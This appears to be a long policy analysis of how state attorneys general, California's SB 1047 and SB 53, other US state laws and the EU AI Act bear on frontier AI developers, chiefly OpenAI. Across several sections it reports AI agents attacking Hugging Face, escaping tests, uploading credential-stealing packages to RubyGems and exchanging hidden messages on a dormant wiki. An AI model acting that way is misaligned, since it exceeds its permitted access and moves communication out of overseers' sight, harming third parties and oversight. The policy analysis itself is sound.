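OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and investors could earn only a limited return. Microsoft's return on its initial investment was limited to 100 times the amount invested. In November 2023 the board briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, which reminded investors that the board had no duty to make them money. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

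OpenAI could not restructure freely, because a charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce that rule. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and had its headquarters in California, so either state's attorney general could sue to block the restructuring.

Investors had meanwhile made some of their funding depend on the restructuring. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that the $6.6 billion from late 2024 would become debt if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary company. In spring 2025 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank committed $30 billion, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. These terms put up to $16.6 billion at risk, about a thousand times the Italian fine. Even if the attorneys general had only a 1 percent chance of blocking the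 plan, the expected amount affected would have been $166 million, more than ten times the fine.

In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the company's structure. Garrison Lovely (2025), who published details of the letter in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, points out that this contradicts earlier press reports that investors wanted more shares than OpenAI could sell. The lawyers also had a reason to exaggerate, since they were trying to persuade Bonta to approve a change to that structure. SoftBank's contract is better evidence of how much the structure mattered, because SoftBank negotiated the right to take its money back before anyone knew how the dispute would end.

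### What the settlement changed

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It said it decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. This account is believable, although companies sometimes flatter officials whose approval they still need. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits had also objected, and Musk had sued, but only the attorneys general could act for the public to protect the charity.

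Supporters called the decision a victory for public pressure, but critics soon began to think it was hollow. The company's old operating agreement put its mission ahead of any duty to make a profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. Lovely found no case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its public purpose. The nonprofit could still dismiss the directors, but would no longer run the business itself. A coalition called Not for Private Gain concluded that the new plan endangered five of the six safeguards it had identified in the old structure and would remove the sixth, the limits on profits.

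SoftBank's finance chief told investors that, from SoftBank's point of view, "nothing has really changed". This is some of the critics' best evidence, because if the concession in the revised plan had seriously weakened the investors' position, SoftBank, as the largest investor, should have objected or asked for better terms. The remark could also mean that the original plan had never promised SoftBank much control.

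The final settlement came in October 2025. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that after a year and a half of investigation and negotiation he had won promises to protect the charitable assets, prioritise safety and keep OpenAI in California. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares in the new company and the power to choose its board.

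Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published more specific terms. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. These terms improve on the spring plan, provided that the board and the committee use them. The power to stop releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally.

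Whether the nonprofit can restrain the company depends largely on whether its directors are independent. The settlement required the nonprofit to add a director who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the settlement, notes that his appointment brought the number of such directors to only two of 11. It says OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent.

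The settlement helped OpenAI raise money. Two months later SoftBank completed an investment of $41 billion, according to The Conversation. The attorneys general didn't slow the company's releases. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, during the negotiations, and GPT-5.2 in December. Bonta had asked for safety and protection of the charity, not slower development, so this isn't a failure by his standards. For anyone who wanted slower development, the deal was probably worse than continued uncertainty.

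### After the approval

The same attorneys general had to use different powers in 2026. California subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and so did Delaware, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). On 16 November Bonta sued, claiming that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

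The suit is about development as well as deployment, unlike the Italian ban or CAIDP's complaint. Arkansas, one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, made an even broader demand. It wants to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Such a court order could delay a new model without Congress passing a new law. But the eight lawsuits are based on consumer-protection laws and mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users, so a judge might find it easier to order a warning or a fine than a halt to research.

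Bonta now has to persuade a judge, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had to persuade him. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, says every major AI lab has the same problem, and points to the safeguards it has added since July. If it loses, it can appeal, and it can keep raising money and training models during the appeal unless a court orders it to stop.

California also has financial reasons to limit its pressure on OpenAI. Companies in the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's decision to sue anyway makes his threat more believable, but he had already shown how much California valued the company by making it promise to stay.

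### Power over a deal that investors were waiting for

The attorneys general had far more leverage over OpenAI's money than the Garante or the FTC did. OpenAI badly wanted to complete a deal, and it first needed the attorneys general to approve it or at least promise not to sue. They didn't have to prove that anyone had been harmed, and investors' deadlines drew closer with every month of negotiation. The Garante and the FTC had to build a case while OpenAI carried on with its business elsewhere.

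OpenAI also couldn't move its charitable assets beyond the reach of the attorneys general without asking them first. Investors knew this and had written the consequences into their contracts. The privacy case in Italy was easier to avoid. OpenAI could block users there and give up a small part of its market, and opening an office in another country could move the case to that country, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

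The earlier funding example suggests what a refusal might have done. If SoftBank had taken back $10 billion of its $30 billion, other investors had cut their contributions by the same third, and nobody had replaced the money, the developer in that example would have fallen behind by almost three months. OpenAI would probably have found some of the money elsewhere, so the real delay might have been shorter. It could have been longer if the holders of the $6.6 billion had also demanded repayment at a bad time.

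The attorneys general may never have had the power to block OpenAI's restructuring just to slow the company down. Their power came from charity law, so they had to argue about whether the new structure served the nonprofit's mission. Such leverage is also rare, because most frontier developers were never controlled by a charity, and OpenAI has now completed its restructuring.

A stock market listing could give officials another opportunity to put pressure on OpenAI. The company filed confidentially to list in June 2026, the same month that 42 attorneys general subpoenaed it (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The attorneys general can't veto the listing, but OpenAI will have to tell prospective shareholders about serious investigations and lawsuits. If investors demand a lower price or wait for the cases to end, that would be better evidence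 of regulatory risk than the Italian ban or the FTC inquiries produced.

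## California's vetoed safety bill and the laws that followed

California Attorney General Bonta's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on general laws, and the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. But California also has a law written for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), by State Senator Scott Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026, fifteen months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill that Wiener had also written. It is still unclear whether the vetoed bill was a waste of effort or made the later law possible.

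### The bill Newsom vetoed

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the ability to shut their models down (the "kill switch"). They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including any in which a model acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of a disaster.

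OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represents San Francisco. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists the main criticisms as the kill switch, new liability for harm caused by AI, and a rule that cloud companies must check who their customers are. Some critics also feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that other people have downloaded. Anthropic came to favor the bill after Wiener amended it, and Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it. OpenAI's opposition suggests that SB 1047 was not a way to protect incumbents, although Bryson interpreted the company's earlier call for regulation that way.

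OpenAI also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Nobody can test this directly because SB 1047 never took effect, but SB 53 has not caused an obvious flight of capital. The Los Angeles Times puts California's share of American venture capital in 2026 at about 90 percent, but also says the state received three times the total for all other states, which would be 75 percent. Either way, most of the money went to California. However, SB 53 is far milder than SB 1047. Companies would also have gained little by leaving, because SB 53's reporting duties apply to models released in California.

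The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That argument is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later, which also applies mostly to the largest models. His other argument, that SB 1047 might hold back innovation, is more consistent with signing SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose their practices and lets them decide what those are. Some of the bill's supporters thought the real reason for the veto was pressure from technology donors.

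### What SB 53 requires

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also formed a group of academics to recommend an alternative, as CalMatters reported. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group asked legislators in a March 2025 draft to consider making companies disclose risks, having a third party evaluate models, and protecting whistleblowers. The group also suggested assessing whether the state needed a way to learn about harmful models. SB 53 draws on the group's principles, according to its text. Singer and Phillips-Robins emphasise this connection, though Singer has some reason to do so as a lead writer of the group's report.

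Most of SB 53's duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies qualify. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took five times the threshold number of operations, which contradicts the Brookings paper's claim that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above any current model.

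Each of these companies must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, responds to incidents and secures its models. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each company sets its own standards but must follow whatever it publishes. If it changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

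The framework must also cover risks from models that only employees use, including the risk that a model evades internal oversight. Companies must periodically send assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 therefore applies to part of development as well as to deployment, but it doesn't limit how fast a company can train new models.

Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They must report deceptive model behavior that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but otherwise only incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also protects employees who work on such risks and report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

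SB 53 does not require a kill switch or identity checks for cloud customers, and it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so companies only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

One minor part of SB 1047 survived almost word for word. According to LegiPlex, a legislation database, the bill would have required a state agency to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute by January 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists the same task with a deadline one year later. The reused wording is good evidence that the later plan came from SB 1047.

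### The return of audits and the kill switch

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026, notes that New York's bill also began with compulsory audits and lost them after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the audit requirement in its SB 315, approved in 2026, so large developers must have an outside audit every year.

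| Measure | Compulsory outside audits | Kill switch or shutdown orders | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | Approved in 2026 |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Yes | Yes | Need legislation |

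CSIS concluded from this record that the strictest proposals had failed and that the kill switch had lost support. That was a fair summary in June, but it was outdated within months. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to study a kill switch and outside audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that both had been in the bill he vetoed.

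Newsom had also just signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for those organisations and until 1 December to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

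The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes much further. Its main proposals, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and that independent organisations test models during training as well as before release. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

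The report also suggests the state might choose which auditor examines which company. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back. If the state assigned the work, auditors would have less reason to please the company.

To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans were losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger passed.

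A shutdown power would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bonta's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Officials can't shut down a model in time if its developer hasn't noticed what it is doing. Audits of OpenAI's monitoring might have helped more, if the auditors had found the weakness and OpenAI had fixed it. A shutdown power might be more useful after a first incident, and OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

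The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement is the only one of these measures clearly aimed at how fast capability grows. It would be a standby power, for use if automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe, and the report advises against imposing a cap immediately. The campaign AI Special Session objects on its page *Newsom* that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late. It wants Newsom to call a special session of the legislature before he leaves office in January.

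### What developers changed

The practice of publishing safety frameworks mostly came before SB 53, which counts against the argument that the law would change what developers regard as normal conduct. In the law's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of the reporting was consistent or sufficient. METR's undated survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers 12 developers with such policies, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

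Companies had also already promised much of the reporting that SB 53 requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI pledge to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praised its flexibility and published a compliance framework before the law took effect. As with the White House commitments, a company can easily accept duties it already meets, and SB 53 also applies to less careful rivals.

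In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also described these frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. All five companies had published some kind of framework before SB 53 passed, so these changes aren't evidence that the law led any developer to publish one when it otherwise wouldn't have.

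OpenAI's case shows how hard it is to attribute a company's safety commitments to one law. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework that promises to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53 covers loss of control but, according to CSIS's comparison, not large-scale manipulation, which the European Union's rules do cover. OpenAI was probably writing for both California and the EU, and might have published much the same document if California had passed no law.

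A law that requires a company to follow its published framework can also fail to protect the company's other promises. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from weakening its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The revision dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to undo changes from that revision.

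The changes most clearly due to SB 53 are hard for outsiders to see. Companies must now give the state private assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, and large developers must maintain anonymous channels for whistleblowers. These requirements could improve safeguards if officials act on the assessments, or if managers fix a problem that an employee reports. No public example of either seems to exist yet.

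### A missed incident and an alleged violation

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53's incident reporting rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the attack triggered none of the law's disclosure duties, so OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary. SB 1047's broader definition of an incident would probably have covered the attack, since the agents acted in ways nobody had asked for.

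In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. OpenAI had opposed the law the year before, and Constantin describes it as the first major developer to ask for changes. But it defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. An agent that copied itself within OpenAI's own systems, for example, would not obviously count. OpenAI also gave up nothing by making the request, so it is weak evidence that the company's attitude had changed.

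A month later the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The group argues that OpenAI had promised to rate its models in the four categories but published no ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI did test the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

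If the Midas Project is right, the fines would total at most $3 million, about a fifth of the Italian fine that the Rome court annulled. They would not deter OpenAI by themselves. But the accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published a specific promise that outsiders could compare with its later reports. Making that comparison possible is a small gain in accountability, though developers may respond by writing vaguer frameworks.

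The Midas Project had to check this itself because the state has no routine way to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", but he does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53.

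His complaint does allege that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, which SB 53 might cover. He may have preferred the older laws because they let him ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 relies mainly on fines. He also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, SB 53 had not given the state the information it needed to investigate the most serious incident of the year.

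### Political money and federal pre-emption

In August 2025, eleven months after the veto, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political committee called Leading the Future. It started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI and oppose those who wanted strict state laws. That November it announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Hochul still signed the act in December.

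The industry was divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The donation was about a fifth of what Anthropic's opponents had started with, but it gave legislators some reason to think they could support regulation and still get industry money.

The industry's allies in Washington tried to override the states. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law to replace them. Congress had not passed one when CSIS finished its analysis in June, and SB 53 was still in force in November.

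Pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) could weaken the state rules or spread them. CSIS recommends that Congress use the state laws as a model, so developers would face one set of duties across the country. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes copying SB 53 because the law lacks a system for verifying compliance. A federal law that copied SB 53 and banned anything stricter would also cancel Illinois's audits and most of California's November proposals.

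### Two judgements of the veto

SB 1047's critics within the safety movement can argue that it achieved nothing itself and provoked powerful opponents. Leicht similarly argues that early advocacy left behind an organised opposition. The law that eventually passed mostly required companies to do what they already did. A more favourable view is that the veto put Newsom under pressure to sign a later bill, because he had rejected a popular one while promising to take the risks seriously, and that companies that had fought audits and liability found a disclosure law easier to accept.

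The documents support a connection between SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener wrote both bills, Newsom commissioned the expert report because of the veto, SB 53 cites that report, and the plan for CalCompute reappeared in the same words. The evidence that SB 1047 caused the industry to organise is weaker. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund a similar committee for the cryptocurrency industry, so it had the money and a model to copy. Hundreds of other state AI bills would have given it a motive even without SB 1047.

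Whether the effort on SB 1047 was wasted also depends on what its supporters would have done instead. If they would have proposed no bill, SB 1047 probably led to a transparency law sooner. If they could have proposed something like SB 53 in 2024, pursuing the stricter bill may have delayed that law by a year. But the same companies might have fought a mild bill harder if they had not just seen a stricter one.

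Private records could help decide between these accounts. If Newsom's staff were already planning a disclosure law before SB 1047 reached his desk, the bill deserves little credit for SB 53. If the founders of Leading the Future privately cited SB 1047 as their reason for starting it, the bill deserves more of the blame for the backlash. Comparing states would help less, because New York legislators wrote the RAISE Act after watching what happened in California.

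SB 1047's supporters have a weaker claim to credit for the November 2026 proposals. Newsom could have revived the kill switch and outside audits at any time after the veto, but he did so only after AI agents had escaped from their tests. Without those incidents, he would probably have left both ideas alone. SB 1047 may still have helped by giving officials a detailed proposal to return to. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and if they copy SB 1047's provisions on audits and shutdowns, its supporters will have a stronger claim to some of the credit.

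## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU law originally covered particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Legislators added rules for the models themselves after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and those rules now apply to every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

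### Who has to do what

Since 2 August 2025, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, tell the businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

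Developers of these models must test them, including by red-teaming. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and sabotage, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks.

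The threshold is already a poor guide to capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, it covers GPT-4 from 2023 but not DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5, which score at least 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Commission can correct for this by designating individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Releasing a model's weights under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

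Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still comply with the law and prove it another way.

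The AI Office could not punish anyone during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. A company with revenue of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, 60 times what Italy's Garante tried to collect from OpenAI. A developer couldn't move such a case to another regulator by opening an office in Ireland, because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

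The Commission may be limited more by its staffing than by its legal powers. In the months before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff members worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

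### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the delays apply mainly to the rules for high-risk systems, although many people call the law a postponement.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
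| Commission's power to fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

Frontier developers therefore got four extra months to mark the output of their existing image and text generators, but no extra time to meet their safety duties. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December.

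### Looking for an effect on development

The duties applied for a year before companies could be fined for breaking them, and that year shows roughly how much the duties achieve by themselves. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). By late August, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor joined the Commission's informal talks about compliance. Writing a summary takes far less work than changing a training run, so if companies put off the summary, the unenforced duties probably did little to change how they trained models. But a summary can also help copyright holders sue, which gives companies a separate reason not to publish one.

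The EU's access to models is a better sign that the approaching fines mattered. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide its Mythos model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Office would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By late July Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine Mythos and was negotiating terms with the Commission. The August deadline may have helped, but Mythos' hacking abilities had also alarmed European officials, and Anthropic had its own reasons to work with the people who defend power grids and banks.

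OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the closest thing to a change in safeguards made for the Act, and the company probably wrote it for both California and the EU. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to delay training any model or train it differently. OpenAI presented the safeguards it added that summer as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report, described in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company blamed the attack on failures of both alignment and security.

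The Act could also help employees get money for safety testing, an effect that no company would announce. They can tell managers that a law will soon require the testing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who do such work in companies, advises policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get companies to build up their capacity for it. Deng and colleagues found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but that staff often still lacked training and support from their organizations. It makes sense that a coming law would help them, because it gives them an argument that doesn't depend on their managers' values.

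The argument applies less clearly to OpenAI and Anthropic. The studies cover fairness, privacy and accessibility as well as safety, at companies of many kinds. Most rely on interviews, with 27 people on average, and only two include a controlled experiment. Staff who credit a coming law for their budget may be right, but interviews can't show what budget they would have had without it. Frontier developers also employed safety researchers before the Act existed, and those researchers compete with other teams for chips as well as money. A law that requires tests might get them enough computing power to run the tests without reducing what the next training run gets.

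In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules but left the rules for general-purpose models alone. If companies spend more on compliance when they expect regulation, those that sell recruitment or credit software should have cut that spending after the proposal, and frontier developers shouldn't have. Internal budgets from both groups would show this better than more interviews.

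### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times, but the best-known cases had little to do with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the US and Britain in March 2023 but not to those in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy authority said it hadn't received enough information. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the US in October 2024 and to those in the EU about five months later. It blamed an EU competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, citing Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about whether privacy law allowed Meta to train on Europeans' data.

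All three happened before the duties for general-purpose models applied, and the companies objected to other laws. They show that a developer will serve Europe later when European law makes a launch risky, but not that the AI Act has this effect. Much better evidence would be a company releasing a model elsewhere, keeping it out of Europe and citing the Act's safety duties, although a company could also use the Act as an excuse when its product isn't ready in the EU's 24 official languages.

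A late European launch would also do little to slow the frontier. In an invented example, the Act requires tests that take four weeks, and a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe. If the developer delays the new model only in Europe, it loses a fifth of the revenue it would lose by delaying the model everywhere, and its researchers can use the model during the tests. Europeans still get the model four weeks late.

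### Whether the rules spread

Supporters of the Act, by contrast, often expect European rules to become global practice. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Companies that sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make a separate product for each market.

Both predictions can be right about the same company, because whether an EU rule changes what customers elsewhere get probably depends on what the rule covers. A developer trains a model once and stores its weights in a few places, so if it improves security or tests for biological risks to comply with EU rules, customers elsewhere benefit too. OpenAI's governance framework fits this pattern, since the company didn't write a separate one for European users. But blocking a feature for users in the EU takes little effort, so rules about features are more likely to give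 Europe a lesser product than to change what the rest of the world gets.

European officials are seeking a global agreement on AI rather than relying on the market to spread their rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports that after Democrats won Congress in November, the EU renewed this push and took the issue to the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A treaty could bind developers that don't sell in Europe, which the Act can't do. Meanwhile, the Act lets the AI Office share some of what companies report with American regulators, so an incident report filed in Brussels might inform officials in Washington who have no power to demand one.

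### What OpenAI reported

On 23 July 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it of the attack on Hugging Face, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. California's law had not required a report. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, so fear of an immediate penalty doesn't explain the notification. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI had admitted it publicly, so the company had little to lose by telling the Commission as well.

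OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other incidents. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI's agents also exchanged messages on a dormant German-language wiki for two months that spring, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It later filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The date matters because the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in full, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach.

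OpenAI may have had a legal argument for staying silent. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might fit the attack on Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

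The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither binds a court. Herbosch thinks the broader interpretation is right, because reporting is meant to keep regulators informed about large risks. But the Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI said it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released while the incident was under way, was also involved. Herbosch considers Sol's involvement the more natural basis for a duty to report, and argues that the report would then have to cover the internal model too.

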